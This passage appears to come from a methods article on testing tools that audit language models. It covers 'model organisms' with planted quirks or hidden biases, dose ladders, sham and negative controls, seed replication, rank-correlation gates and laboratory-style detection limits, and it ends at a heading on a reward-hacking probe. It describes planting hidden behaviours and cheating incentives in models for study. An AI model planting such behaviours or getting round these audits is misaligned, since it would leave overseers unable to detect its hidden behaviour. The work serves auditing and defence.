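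They planted each quirk with seven recipes. Six trained the model after it was otherwise finished, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), imitation of example conversations, or documents that conveyed the quirk indirectly. Each of these three methods had one version with only quirk data and another with an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh, integrated DPO, put the quirk into less than 2.5 per cent of the data for the model's original preference training.

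The researchers adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training until the variants showed a quirk about equally often. A language model judged one response to each of 435 test prompts meant to bring out the quirk. In the main comparison, nearly all variants showed it at a rate within 6 percentage points of the integrated variant's. On 1,000 unrelated prompts, no trained model in that comparison showed its quirk more than 1 per cent of the time. The researchers also excluded the submarine models trained on documents, because an investigator could often guess the OLMo versions' quirk from ordinary outputs alone.

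Matching rates to within six percentage points is too loose for a rare behaviour. The OLMo models with the Italian-food quirk showed it in 9.2 to 14.5 per cent of responses, compared with 3.0 per cent for the model without it, so the increase was nearly twice as large in one variant as in another. The submarine quirk is a better test because its rates were much higher. The table shows results for its OLMo variants when the logit lens was applied to the difference between each organism and its ancestor. Each reading is the average probability of submarine-related words at the lens's best layer. The numbers of planted examples were calculated from the published totals and mixing ratios.

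| Recipe | Planted examples seen | Responses with the quirk | Logit-lens reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | about 7,000 | 80.5% | 0.034 |
| DPO, mixed | 320 | 77.5% | 0.095 |
| DPO, unmixed | 368 | 74.9% | 0.208 |
| Conversations, mixed | 1,520 | 76.6% | 0.162 |
| Conversations, unmixed | 1,040 | 75.2% | 0.687 |

The readings differ by a factor of 20, but the behaviour hardly changes. An auditor who used the readings to measure behaviour would place the integrated model far below the others, although it mentions submarines at least as often. The number of planted examples also varies about twentyfold, so it is no better as a measure of behaviour.

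The other tools' readings also varied widely, and the order of the recipes changed from quirk to quirk. The most consistent result was that integrated DPO gave the lowest or nearly the lowest readings in every family, both for steering and for *activation oracles* (language models trained to describe another model's activations in words). When Szablewski and colleagues changed only the data source for the submarine quirk, replacing adapted real examples with synthetic ones, the readings generally fell even though the behaviour occurred at a similar rate.

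Training the OLMo cake models on three different orderings of the data produced little variation in the tools' readings in most cases. This is reassuring, but the tools could barely detect the cake quirk, so their readings were close to zero and had little room to vary. Repeating the test with the submarine quirk would be much more informative.

### Distillation and mixing

The largest overall drop came from *distillation*, in which a student model learns from a teacher's answers. Szablewski and colleagues trained 96 students, each on a different base model from its teacher, and matched their behaviour as before. The activation oracle described each student's activations on unrelated prompts, and an investigator who didn't know the quirk tried to guess it from the descriptions. The investigator guessed correctly 41.1 per cent of the time for the originally trained organisms and 16.3 per cent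 for students of trained teachers.

The drop depended heavily on how the teacher was trained. Accuracy was 28.9 per cent for students of teachers trained on conversations, 21.7 for those trained on documents, and 5.6 for those trained with DPO. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that ordinary organisms are easy to read partly because of the unnatural style of their training data, which a student is not trained on. If an experimenter switched to distilled data halfway up a ladder, the tool's reading could drop sharply while the behaviour stayed the same.

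Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect. Across eight comparisons of OLMo models, it substantially lowered the oracle's accuracy in two, raised it in two and left it about the same in four. Among the students, mixing lowered accuracy by an average of 17.4 points when the teacher had learned from conversations, but raised it by 9.8 points when the teacher had learned from documents.

This seems to contradict Minder and colleagues, who found large reductions with far less unrelated data. The results may differ partly because they held the number of planted documents fixed and let the behaviour weaken, while Szablewski and colleagues trained the mixed variants until the behaviour matched. For the cake quirk with DPO, the mixed version took about 6,750 planted examples and the unmixed one 2,688. This difference in training can't fully explain the results, because two of Minder and colleagues'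 three models lost much of the trace with only a modest loss of the planted belief.

As Szablewski and colleagues point out, they matched the behaviour within each family but didn't vary its strength. The quirks that appeared more often were also easier to detect, but they were different quirks, so the comparison can't show the effect of strength. A ladder would fill this gap. An experimenter could train the submarine quirk to rates of 30, 45, 60 and 75 per cent with each of three recipes. (The starting point for OLMo is about 21 per cent, because the original model already mentions submarines that often.) If the reading rises by 0.1 for every 10 points of behaviour, but recipes with equal behaviour differ by 0.3, the tool can't place a model of unknown origin to within less than about 30 points. In general,

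$$\text{uncertainty in behaviour} \approx \frac{\text{spread between recipes}}{\text{slope of the reading}}.$$

A tool with a large spread could still work well among models trained with one known recipe.

### Damage to general ability

Matching the behaviour doesn't ensure that the models are otherwise alike. Wang and colleagues propose comparing every organism with its base model on five measures:

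- *Behaviour*: how often the organism shows the planted behaviour, with and without the feature that should trigger it.
- *Knowledge*: accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and on questions from the organism's own field where it has one.
- *Conversation*: the quality of its answers to ordinary requests, scored by a language model on a test called MT-Bench.
- *Natural reasoning*: whether a language model can tell the organism's worked solutions to mathematics problems from the base model's. An accuracy of 50 per cent means that it can't.
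- *Natural activations*: how many of the words decoded from the activation difference on ordinary text are related to the planted behaviour. This is close to Minder and colleagues' test.

A single measure can miss the damage. One of the cake organisms, trained on conversations mixed with unrelated data, scored 37.2 per cent on MMLU, close to its base model's 38.6, but its conversation score fell from 5.34 to 3.85. Wang and colleagues also cite a check of released organisms in which many had become worse at following instructions and less coherent in their preferences, although most still did well on MMLU. In the same check, a group of Qwen organisms from AuditBench mentioned made-up names from their training documents in about 15 per cent of completions, often in response to unrelated prompts.

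Unrelated training data can also change how a model writes its reasoning. Wang and colleagues mixed chat data into the training of their medical organisms, and the reasoning became less natural in all six comparisons. With one chat dataset, 11.1 per cent of the organisms' worked solutions used bullet lists, compared with 1.5 per cent of the base model's. To find the cause, they trained models on the chat data alone, and the reasoning became less natural to a similar degree. On a ladder that fills its lower rungs with chat data, this style would get stronger as the dose fell.

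Wang and colleagues reran the logit lens and found a correlation of +0.76 between its success and MMLU scores. This is one reason to check ability at every rung, but the correlation may depend on how the lens is used. The rank correlation with the same MMLU scores is only about +0.14 for the readings that Szablewski and colleagues published for the 19 organisms, using the difference from the ancestor. In the submarine family, the organism with the highest MMLU score had the lowest reading. This doesn't refute the link, because many of the published readings are close to zero, where their order is mostly noise. But it makes me doubt that a correction for ability based on one set of organisms would work on another.

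Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in their medical organisms using the Jacobian lens, a relative of the logit lens that corrects for how activations change between layers. Among organisms biased by a patient's race, the lens revealed more bias-related words in those with better medical accuracy (a correlation of +0.49). Among organisms biased by gender, it revealed fewer in those that were better at conversation (−0.40).

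Statistical adjustment is even less useful if ability falls at every rung, because the dose and the loss of ability then rise together and no regression can separate their effects. It is better to prevent the loss, and the choice of training method can help. For the age bias, organisms trained with DPO kept 87.5 per cent of the base model's medical accuracy, compared with 74.1 per cent after ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and both groups met the same minimum standard for the planted behaviour.

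### When the task gets easier

A reading can also track the ladder because the investigator's task changes. Wang and colleagues saw this in 80 organisms, each trained on a hidden rule for deciding whether to buy a car. Investigators with different tools were better at recovering the rule from organisms with higher MMLU and conversation scores, so it looked as if the tools worked better on less damaged models.

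But one investigator had no tool and never interacted with the organism. It saw only ten decisions that followed the rule, yet its success was just as strongly correlated with the organism's ability. The organism's general knowledge couldn't have affected those ten decisions. The complexity of the rule caused the correlation, because simpler rules were easier to guess and training on them did less damage. Once Wang and colleagues controlled for complexity, none of the correlations remained significant.

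If a stronger behaviour is also more obvious in the outputs, an investigator with a tool would do better at higher doses on the ladder even if the tool contributed nothing. Comparing its score with that of the same investigator without the tool's output shows how much the tool adds, and this requires no extra training.

### Positive and negative controls in a medical audit

A *positive control* is a case in which the tool should find something, and a *negative control* is one in which it shouldn't. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, show how both can go wrong. To find out which visual features make an image classifier diagnose skin cancer, they use a tool that generates pictures of skin lesions with seven adjustable features, such as irregular pigmentation or a blue-whitish veil. The tool turns up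 one feature while keeping the other settings fixed, then measures the change in the classifier's raw output.

For positive controls, they trained classifiers to recognise one feature each, using the quarter of pictures with the highest scores for that feature and the quarter with the lowest. The audit failed on the veil classifier, so it broke their preset rule for a valid audit. They traced the problem to the control. Hardly any pictures had a veil, so the two groups differed by only 0.33 standard deviations in veil but by 1.22 in visible blood vessels. The classifier had probably learned to recognise the blood vessels, and the audit's readings were consistent with that. But the veil setting was also unreliable, so the audit might have performed poorly even with a good control.

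TCAV, the concept-testing tool from the caption experiments, passed the same veil test. The result was misleading because TCAV's examples of a veil came from the same scores as the classifier's labels and had the same bias. With a flawed positive control, a good tool can therefore fail and a tool that shares the flaw can pass.

Rahman and colleagues then built better controls by pairing pictures that differed in one feature and were similar in the other six. The audit found the intended feature in all 16 new classifiers, and TCAV found it in 11. To check that this didn't depend on one set of labels, they made another set of controls with a separate scoring model, and all 12 passed the audit. Pairs that were balanced according to one scoring model could still differ by up to 0.90 standard deviations according to the other. An experimenter who matches the rungs of a ladder on a measure of style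 or topic should check the match with a second measure.

The negative controls were 18 classifiers trained on randomly shuffled cancer labels. These should have had no real preference for any feature, but the usual significance test still gave positive results in 13 per cent of cases. The test treated each generated picture as independent evidence. More pictures make the estimate for one classifier more precise, but they don't measure how much classifiers vary by chance. Four of the 18 would have passed as positive controls for pigmentation, because pigmentation happened to have the largest effect in those four.

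A single negative control can also mislead if its outputs barely vary. Their first one hardly responded to anything, which seemed to be a good result for the audit, but its outputs on real pictures had a standard deviation of only 0.12, compared with 2.1 to 3.4 for the cancer classifiers. Relative to that variation, its largest response was 0.47 times the typical value for the cancer classifiers, well above the 0.25 limit they had set for the unscaled version.

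They therefore used a standardised margin,

$$m = \frac{e_{\text{target}} - e_{\text{next}}}{\sigma},$$

where $e_{\text{target}}$ is the effect of the intended feature, $e_{\text{next}}$ is the largest effect of any other feature, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the classifier's outputs on real pictures. This separated 23 of 24 positive controls for three features from all the shuffled-label classifiers. For a fourth feature, signs of regression in the lesion, the margins were close to zero, although those controls had passed the earlier test. Rahman and colleagues chose this measure after seeing the results, so it needs a fresh test. The same scaling would be useful for a language-model probe whose readings are more spread out in some models than in others.

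### Which controls to include

Each control addresses a different explanation for a rising reading.

| Control | How to make it | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Several blanks | Train in the same way with no incentive for the behaviour | The reading comes from fine-tuning in general |
| Uninformative cue | Keep the cue in the prompts but shuffle it over the answers | The tool detects the cue and not reliance on it |
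| Sham ladder | Grade something harmless in the same steps | The tool follows the topic, the style or the size of the change |
| Matched behaviour | Reach the same reliance with at least two recipes | The tool detects the recipe |
| Several seeds | Repeat the training at each dose | The order of the rungs is an accident of single runs |
| Ability checks | Test knowledge, conversation, reasoning and the trained task at every rung | The tool detects damage |
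| Investigator without the tool | Give it the same outputs but no readings | The behaviour has simply become easier to see |

For behaviours without a cue, experimenters can shuffle the reward. If a reinforcement-learning ladder gives a bonus for cheating, a control run can give the same bonus equally often to randomly chosen answers. The model then receives the same range of rewards but learns nothing about which behaviour earns the bonus.

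The sham ladder needs the most thought. For a cheating series like Wilhelm and colleagues', it could use honest solutions to the same tasks, in the same shares. Each sham model would share the topic, format and amount of task data with its counterpart, but would have no examples of cheating. If $u$ is reliance and $s_d$ stands for the side effects at dose $d$, the difference between the two readings is

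$$g(u_d, s_d) - g(u_0, s_d),$$

where $u_0$ is the reliance of a model with no incentive. The side effects are the same in both terms, so only the change in reliance can produce a difference.

Suppose a tool returns 0.20, 0.35, 0.50 and 0.65 on four rungs. If the sham models score 0.20, 0.33, 0.47 and 0.60, the differences are 0, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.05. The tool's readings are in perfect order, but most of the rise comes from the data. The small remainder could still be real, but the experimenter would need repeated runs to find out.

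This only works if the sham models have the same side effects as the real ones and no change in the behaviour. Training on honest solutions may make a sham model more honest than the blank, which would exaggerate the difference between real and sham models, so the experimenter has to measure reliance in the sham models too. It may also damage ability less than training on cheating does. A second sham could reproduce the damage, for example by training on random mistakes that don't favour any one trick, until the models match the real ladder on the ability checks. The tool may also become more or less sensitive as the side effects grow, so the differences between real and sham models may not be proportional to reliance.

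If compute is limited, I would train a few sham models at the highest dose first, since most side effects should be largest there. If the auditing tool gives them about the same readings as the blanks, the side effects they share with the real model are unlikely to explain the rise, and the lower sham rungs can probably wait. The style of the filler data is an exception because its effect is strongest at the lowest doses. Using honest solutions to the same tasks as filler on every rung of the real ladder would largely avoid that problem.

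## Testing for a monotone response and finding the detection limit

### The trained model is the unit of replication

A model on a ladder can answer thousands of prompts, so it is easy to mistake many readings from very few models for a large sample. *What exactly is ‘N’ in cell culture and animal experiments?* (Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò, 2018) distinguishes the *experimental unit*, which a researcher independently assigns to a treatment, from the *observational unit*, which the researcher measures. Only experimental units count towards the sample size. For example, weighing the brains of one male and one female mouse five times each gives ten measurements, but they can't be used to test whether male mice have heavier brains. Treating observational units as experimental units is called *pseudoreplication*, and Lazic and colleagues found it in 46 per cent of the 200 animal studies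 they checked.

In a ladder of graded incentives, the experimenter assigns a dose to each training run. The experimental unit is therefore the trained model, and each prompt only gives another observation of it.

Suppose that a tool's scores vary from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation (SD) of 0.30, and that models trained at the same dose with different seeds differ in their true average with an SD of 0.03. The variance of one model's reading over $m$ prompts is

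$$\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{prompt}}^2}{m}.$$

With 1,000 prompts, the first term is 0.0009 and the second is 0.00009. An experimenter who considers only the prompts would calculate a standard error of 0.013 for the difference between two models, and would call any gap above 0.026 significant at the 5 per cent level. But the real SD of that difference is 0.044, so the experimenter would find a significant difference in 55 per cent of pairs trained at the same dose. With 10,000 prompts, this rises to 85 per cent, because the extra prompts shrink the calculated error but not the differences between seeds. Spreading the original 1,000 prompts over five models trained at the same dose, with 200 prompts each, cuts the standard error of the average reading at that dose from 0.031 to 0.016.

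This has happened with real models. Hoque and Hossain (2026), in *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks*, fine-tuned a model to pick the one true statement out of three about a picture. With one seed, they found an apparent dose response. The error rate on 1,000 test items was 4.9 per cent with 2,000 training examples, 3.9 per cent with 2,348 and 3.5 per cent with 2,600, and the 95 per cent interval for the first drop excluded zero. The trend disappeared when they trained three fresh seeds at each size, which gave average error rates of 3.97, 4.03 and 4.07 per cent. The interval had accounted for variation in the choice of test items, but not between training seeds. Hoque and Hossain note that three seeds can rule out only large effects, so more data might still help a little.

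The spread between seeds also has to be estimated separately for each tool. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), changing the seed of a 35-billion-parameter model's fine-tuning lowered its average score from 76.2 to 68.7 and its logic score from 56.2 to 35.6. The training was meant to make the model reason in Greek, and 100 per cent of its reasoning was in Greek with both seeds.

Copies of a model saved during one training run don't count as separate replicates, and *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) treats them as repeated measurements of that run.

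The simplest correct analysis is to average each model's results across prompts and use only those averages, one reading per model. To include the uncertainty from the prompts, an experimenter can use the *Multi-Bootstrap* from *The MultiBERTs* (2021), which repeatedly resamples both the seeds and the test items. Aliyev and Rustamov (2026), in *A Controlled, Internally Audited Negative Result*, also resampled both seeds and test videos when comparing deepfake detectors. But resampling can't compensate for having too few seeds. With only three normally distributed readings, the ordinary bootstrap underestimates the standard error of their mean by about 28 per cent on average.

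### Measuring order and trend

*Spearman's rank correlation* compares two rankings of the same models, here by dose and by reading. If $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks and there are no ties, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

*Kendall's rank correlation* looks at every pair of models. With $C$ pairs in the right order and $D$ in the wrong one,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

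A $\tau$ of 0.6 means that 80 per cent of the pairs are in the right order, which makes it easier to interpret than $\rho$. Both statistics suit a ladder with one reading per dose, or a comparison of readings against measured reliance, where every model has its own value.

With several models at each dose, the *Jonckheere-Terpstra test* is better. It counts the pairs of models from different doses in which the higher-dose model has the higher reading, with a tie counting as half. If readings are unrelated to dose, the count $J$ should be about half the number of pairs. Shuffling the readings among the models many times shows how far $J$ differs from that by chance. Averaging the readings across seeds and ranking the averages would lose these comparisons between individual models.

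*Isotonic regression* finds the non-decreasing curve closest to the readings, measured by squared error. If two neighbouring doses have averages of 0.20 and 0.16, in that order, and equal numbers of models, it replaces both averages with 0.18. It repeats this process until no drops remain. The fitted curve isn't evidence of a monotone response, because the method fits a non-decreasing curve to any data. The curve is useful after a trend test, when the experimenter needs to convert readings into doses.

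A trend can be significant even if the response doesn't rise at every step. In *Repetition Without Exclusivity*, Cacioli (2026) trained 45 small language models, five for each combination of size and training length, and tested whether naming an object more often in a prompt made the model more likely to name it again. The dose was the number of repetitions, from none to three. The trend was significant in all nine combinations. But for the largest models with the longest training, the response rose at every step in only 12 of 25 cases, just short of the majority Cacioli had required in advance. Most of the reversals came after the first repetition.

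Pooling ladders built for different behaviours can create or hide a correlation if some behaviours are easier to detect than others. Wang and colleagues dealt with this by subtracting each quirk family's average from both variables before ranking the models.

### How often a useless tool passes

Northen and Wang required a tool's readings to have a rank correlation of at least 0.90 with the dose. How strict this requirement is depends on the number of doses. If the readings are unrelated to the dose, every order is equally likely, and the chance of passing is the number of orders that pass divided by the number of possible orders. *Patterns in Random Permutations* (2018) uses equally likely orders as the starting point for such tests.

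With five doses, $n(n^2-1) = 120$, so

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{\sum d_i^2}{20},$$

and a tool passes if $\sum d_i^2$ is 2 or less. A perfect order gives 0. Swapping two neighbours moves each by one rank and gives $1 + 1 = 2$, so $\rho$ is exactly 0.90. Any other order gives at least 4. There are four neighbouring pairs to swap, which makes five passing orders out of $5! = 120$.

| Doses | Correlation after one neighbouring swap | Orders that pass | Chance of passing |
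|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 1 in 6 | 16.7% |
| 4 | 0.80 | 1 in 24 | 4.2% |
| 5 | 0.90 | 5 in 120 | 4.2% |
| 6 | 0.94 | 6 in 720 | 0.8% |

Going from four doses to five doesn't make the gate stricter, because five doses can pass with one adjacent pair out of order. Requiring more than 0.90 instead of at least 0.90 would cut the chance that a random ordering of five doses passes to 1 in 120. A gate of 0.90 on Kendall's $\tau$ does the same, since swapping one adjacent pair among five doses lowers $\tau$ to 0.80.

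These chances apply to one tool and one expected direction. If an experimenter tries ten unrelated useless tools on a five-dose ladder, the chance that at least one passes is 35 per cent. Testing one probe at ten layers carries a similar but smaller risk, because the readings are usually correlated. Accepting a strong correlation in either direction doubles each useless tool's chance of passing.

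Counting orders is also safer than using the software's p-value. Yu and Hutson (2020) show in *A Robust Spearman Correlation Coefficient Permutation Test* that the usual test of Spearman's correlation performs poorly in small samples.

Another possible score is the share of steps from one level to the next in which the reading rises. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) used it on a model that estimates psychological traits, replacing low-level evidence for each trait with high-level evidence over four levels. The model's estimates rose in 99.4 per cent of steps for questionnaires and 94.7 per cent for narratives. Random readings would rise in about 50 per cent of steps, so the lowest score among the comparison models on questionnaires, 67 per cent, is only about 17 points above chance.

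### Shapes that a rank correlation hides

Ranks contain no information about how far apart the readings are. A five-dose ladder could give any of these results:

| Shape | Readings, from lowest to highest dose | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Blind at low doses | 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.13, 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Early plateau | 0.10, 0.50, 0.51, 0.52, 0.53 | 1.00 |
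| Reversal at the top | 0.10, 0.30, 0.50, 0.90, 0.60 | 0.90 |

The *threshold* is the dose at which readings begin to rise clearly above the blank. The slope of the response is close to zero on a *plateau* and negative in a *reversal*. All four tools in the table would pass a gate of 0.90, although the second misses almost everything below the top dose and the fourth gives a lower reading for the most heavily trained model than for the model one dose below it.

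The second and third cases are particularly easy to mistake for good results, because differences of 0.01 may be noise, and three models in a blind region have a 1 in 6 chance of falling into the right order by luck. An experimenter should report the size of each step with an interval based on the spread between models. The steps should also be plotted against reliance as well as dose, because a plateau may come from training.

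*Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) gives an extreme case from steering, where the dose is the strength of an edit to the model's activations. All 48 refusal curves had a Spearman correlation of 1 over ten doses. Yet no edit moved the model close enough to its target at the standard strength, and none passed the test of pushing the behaviour in the opposite direction.

### A detection limit from laboratory practice

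Medical laboratories have a standard way to find the smallest amount of a substance that a test can detect. The guideline is CLSI's *Evaluation of Detection Capability for Clinical Laboratory Measurement Procedures* (CLSI is the Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute), and Armbruster and Pry (2008), in *Limit of Blank, Limit of Detection and Limit of Quantitation*, explain its formulas. The first step is to find the *limit of the blank*, the highest reading that a sample without the substance is likely to give:

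$$\text{LoB} = \text{mean}_{\text{blank}} + 1.645\,\text{SD}_{\text{blank}}.$$

If the readings are normally distributed, 5 per cent of blanks exceed this limit. The second step adds a margin for the spread of samples that contain a little of the substance:

$$\text{LoD} = \text{LoB} + 1.645\,\text{SD}_{\text{low}}.$$

A sample whose average reading is at the LoD has a 5 per cent chance of giving a reading below the limit of the blank and being missed.

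Suppose that a ladder's blanks have a mean reading of 0.10 and an SD of 0.03. The limit of the blank is $0.10 + 1.645 \times 0.03 = 0.149$. If models at a low dose have an SD of 0.04, the detection limit as a reading is $0.149 + 1.645 \times 0.04 = 0.215$. The detection limit as a dose is the lowest dose at which the average reading reaches 0.215, so finding it requires the response curve.

An older method estimates the detection limit from blanks alone, typically as their mean plus two SDs. Armbruster and Pry quote the objection that this "defines only the ability to measure nothing". A probe that returned 0.10 for every model, with a little noise, would have an excellent limit of the blank but could not detect reliance. Armbruster and Pry also recommend using the raw signal, because many laboratory instruments report every low value as zero. A tool that rounds weak scores down to zero would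 likewise hide the spread of its blanks.

Both formulas treat the means and SDs as known, which is reasonable only with many models. With $n$ models, the limit for one new blank becomes

$$\bar{y} + t_{n-1}\,s\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{n}},$$

where $\bar y$ and $s$ are the mean and SD of the blanks and $t_{n-1}$ is the 95 per cent point of Student's $t$ distribution. The same multiplier replaces 1.645 for the low-dose models. If the measured values stay at 0.10, 0.03 and 0.04, the limits are:

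| Models in each group | Limit of the blank | Detection limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.201 | 0.336 |
| 5 | 0.170 | 0.263 |
| 7 | 0.162 | 0.245 |
| 20 | 0.153 | 0.224 |
| 60 | 0.151 | 0.218 |

With three seeds per group, the reading has to rise more than twice as far above the blank mean as the simple formula suggests. The SD estimate is also very uncertain. A measured SD of 0.03 from three blanks is compatible with a true value between 0.016 and 0.19.

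Laboratories use far more samples. Armbruster and Pry give 60 replicates for establishing a limit and 20 for verifying one. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Definition and Procedure for the Determination of the Method Detection Limit* (2016) allows fewer, but still requires at least seven blanks and seven samples with a known low amount, prepared in three batches on different days. Even then, the true limit could be about half or twice the estimate. When compute for the ladder is limited, seven of each seems a sensible minimum to me.

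It also matters whether a laboratory counts measurements or separately prepared blanks. *Establishment and Application of a Quantitative Lipemia Index as a Novel Indicator* reports 70 measurements of blanks, from five preparations of salt water, each measured twice a day for seven days. This is reasonable when preparations of salt water are much alike and most of the variation comes from the instrument. Trained blanks can differ a great deal, so 70 measurements of five of them would still give only five replicates.

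EPA's procedure excludes methods for which nobody can prepare a low-level sample. A reinforcement-learning ladder without intermediate models has the same problem.

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, derive a related limit for a different audit, which asks what share of a benchmark's questions a model saw in training. Let $e$ be the average gap in the detector's score between seen and unseen questions, divided by the SD for unseen ones. With $m$ questions, the smallest share that the auditor would detect 80 per cent of the time is about

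$$\alpha_{\min} \approx \frac{2.486}{e\sqrt{m}}.$$

For $e = 0.5$ and 1,000 questions, the detection limit is 16 per cent. More questions lower this limit because the audit is about the questions one model saw, and each question is a separate unit. On a ladder, differences between models set a minimum detection limit that more prompts can't reduce.

When Shihab and colleagues used a formula of this kind to plan small audits, it failed in all nine settings that had passed their validity checks. Simulating the actual test worked better. A ladder's detection limit should also be checked, ideally on new models trained at the claimed dose. If the limit is right, about 1 in 20 should score below the limit of the blank.

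A negative result is hard to interpret without a detection limit, because the audit may have missed a real effect. *CleanScore* (2026), another method for auditing benchmark scores, was tested in simulations with a planted ten-point advantage on the public version of a benchmark. Its full decision rule detected the advantage in only 5 per cent of audits on one benchmark and 11 per cent on another.

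### Separating dose from reliance

To check whether a tool responds to anything besides reliance that changes with the dose, an experimenter can use the *partial correlation*, which estimates how strongly the reading $y$ follows the dose $d$ among models with equal reliance $u$:

$$r_{yd \cdot u} = \frac{r_{yd} - r_{yu}\,r_{du}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{yu}^2)(1-r_{du}^2)}}.$$

If the tool responds only to reliance, the partial correlation between dose and reading, controlling for reliance, should be zero. But this result is very sensitive to errors in measuring reliance. Suppose that true reliance correlates at 0.95 with both dose and reading, and that dose and reading correlate at $0.95^2 = 0.9025$, so the partial correlation is exactly zero. If noise makes up about 10 per cent of the variance in measured reliance, its correlations with dose and reading both fall to 0.9025. The partial correlation then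 rises to 0.47, and a tool that responds only to reliance appears to be detecting the dose.

Statistical corrections for this noise can fail when there are few repeated measurements. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (2026) tested a correction that divides a Spearman correlation by the square root of the reliability estimated from three replicates, and the correction failed in the paper's pre-registered simulation. Measuring reliance on more questions is safer.

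An experimenter can also compare models directly. Among models trained at the same dose, those with higher reliance should have higher readings. Models with nearly equal reliance should have about the same reading even if their doses differ. Both comparisons need several seeds per dose, and the second works only if the ranges of reliance at neighbouring doses meet or overlap.

### What to fix before seeing the readings

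Each of these tests involves choices that could make a weak tool look good. An experimenter should write down the following after the pilot, before running the tool on the ladder:

- the expected direction, and whether the tool is meant to follow dose or reliance
- the doses, the number of models at each, and the number of blanks
- the exact version of the tool, including its prompts, its layer and how it turns many scores into one reading
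- the main test, its cutoff, and the correction if several tools or layers take part
- the rules for ties and for failed training runs
- the size of drop that counts as a reversal, and how little rise counts as a plateau
- the error rates for the detection limit
- the results that would lead to a verdict of "pass", "fail" or "can't tell"

Zhang's steering experiments show why the direction should be written down. In one setting on science questions, each of the three selection methods gave four seeds with a correlation of 0.95 or above and four with −0.95 or below. A gate that ignored the sign would have passed all of them, even though half of the edits pushed the model the wrong way.

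Choosing the best version after seeing the results is just as risky. Hoque and Hossain's best fine-tuned model, out of 16, had an error rate of 3.5 per cent, but three new models trained with the same recipe averaged 4.07 per cent. The best of 16 probe layers on a ladder would probably also do worse when retested. For several planned tests, Wang and colleagues used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results.

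Sometimes an experimenter finds a real mistake after seeing the results. When Aliyev and Rustamov audited their own negative result, they found eight defects, four of which biased the experiment against the method under test. They repaired the experiment and labelled each result as planned before the first comparison, planned after the audit, or unplanned.

### A worked example with invented data

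The readings in this example are invented. A probe is meant to detect a model's reliance on a cue, and the experimenter expects its reading to rise. The ladder has seven blanks, which are models trained with a shuffled cue, and five models at each of four levels of cue reliability. Each reading is an average over 1,000 prompts. The brackets show each model's reliance, measured on other questions.

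| Cue reliability | Readings (reliance) | Mean reading | Mean reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, blank | 0.06, 0.07, 0.08, 0.11, 0.12, 0.12, 0.14 (all near 0%) | 0.10 | 0% |
| 0.82 | 0.14 (4%), 0.12 (7%), 0.19 (10%), 0.18 (12%), 0.22 (17%) | 0.17 | 10% |
| 0.87 | 0.24 (20%), 0.30 (24%), 0.38 (37%), 0.35 (44%), 0.43 (50%) | 0.34 | 35% |
| 0.91 | 0.41 (48%), 0.53 (61%), 0.49 (67%), 0.57 (70%), 0.55 (79%) | 0.51 | 65% |
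| 0.96 | 0.53 (82%), 0.56 (88%), 0.50 (91%), 0.54 (93%), 0.52 (96%) | 0.53 | 90% |

The mean reading rises with each of the five doses, so Spearman's correlation between dose and mean reading is 1. The Jonckheere-Terpstra test compares every pair of models from different doses. The higher-dose model has the higher reading in 275 of the 290 pairs, counting ties as half. Chance would give 145 with an SD of 23.4, so the result is 5.6 SDs above chance, which is very strong evidence of a trend.

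However, the probe's reading rose by only 0.02 over the last step (95 per cent interval about −0.06 to 0.10), while mean reliance rose by 25 points. If the reading had kept its previous slope relative to reliance, it would have risen by 0.14, which is outside the interval. The reading has therefore levelled off, and the cause isn't a ceiling in the models' behaviour.

With seven blanks and five low-dose models, the limit of the blank is 0.162 and the detection limit is a reading of 0.256. Linear interpolation between the means places the detection limit at a cue reliability of about 0.845, or 23 per cent reliance. At a cue reliability of 0.82, two of the five models fall below the limit of the blank, so the probe would often miss such models. At 0.87, all five are above the limit of the blank.

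The experimenter can now convert a new model's reading into a *dose-equivalent range*, the doses at which a model from this ladder could plausibly give that reading. For each dose, the range that should contain 95 per cent of new readings is $\bar{y} \pm t\,s\sqrt{1+1/n}$, this time with the two-sided value of $t$:

| Cue reliability | 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected readings | 0.02–0.18 | 0.05–0.29 | 0.12–0.56 | 0.32–0.70 | 0.46–0.60 |

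A reading of 0.30 is consistent with only one tested dose, 0.87, so its dose-equivalent range lies between 0.82 and 0.91. A reading of 0.15 is consistent with every dose from the blank to 0.87, and a reading of 0.54 with every dose from 0.87 up. These ranges are wide partly because models trained at the same dose differ in reliance. Converting readings to reliance instead of dose avoids that problem. If the noise at higher doses has the same SD as the blanks, 0.03, a reading of 0.30 corresponds to roughly 20 to 39 per cent reliance, and a reading of 0.54 to about 60 per cent or more.

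In 29 of the 40 pairs of trained models with the same dose, the model with higher reliance also has the higher reading. Shuffling the readings within each dose would produce agreement at least this high about 2 per cent of the time. The agreement holds in 25 of the 30 pairs at the three lower doses and 4 of the 10 at the top dose, as expected from the plateau.

Three pairs of models from neighbouring doses have nearly equal reliance (17 and 20 per cent, 50 and 48, and 79 and 82). Within these pairs, the reading changes by +0.02, −0.02 and −0.02 from the lower dose to the higher. Given noise of 0.03 per model, dose alone could still have an average effect of up to about 0.04, far less than the rises of 0.17 between the middle doses.

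If a sham ladder gives flat readings, the probe passes the test as a detector of reliance above roughly 23 per cent, and it can rank models up to an average reliance of about 65 per cent. It fails as a measure of stronger reliance, so an auditor could use it to choose models for closer inspection, but not to decide which of two heavily affected models is worse.

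## Calibrating a reward-hacking probe

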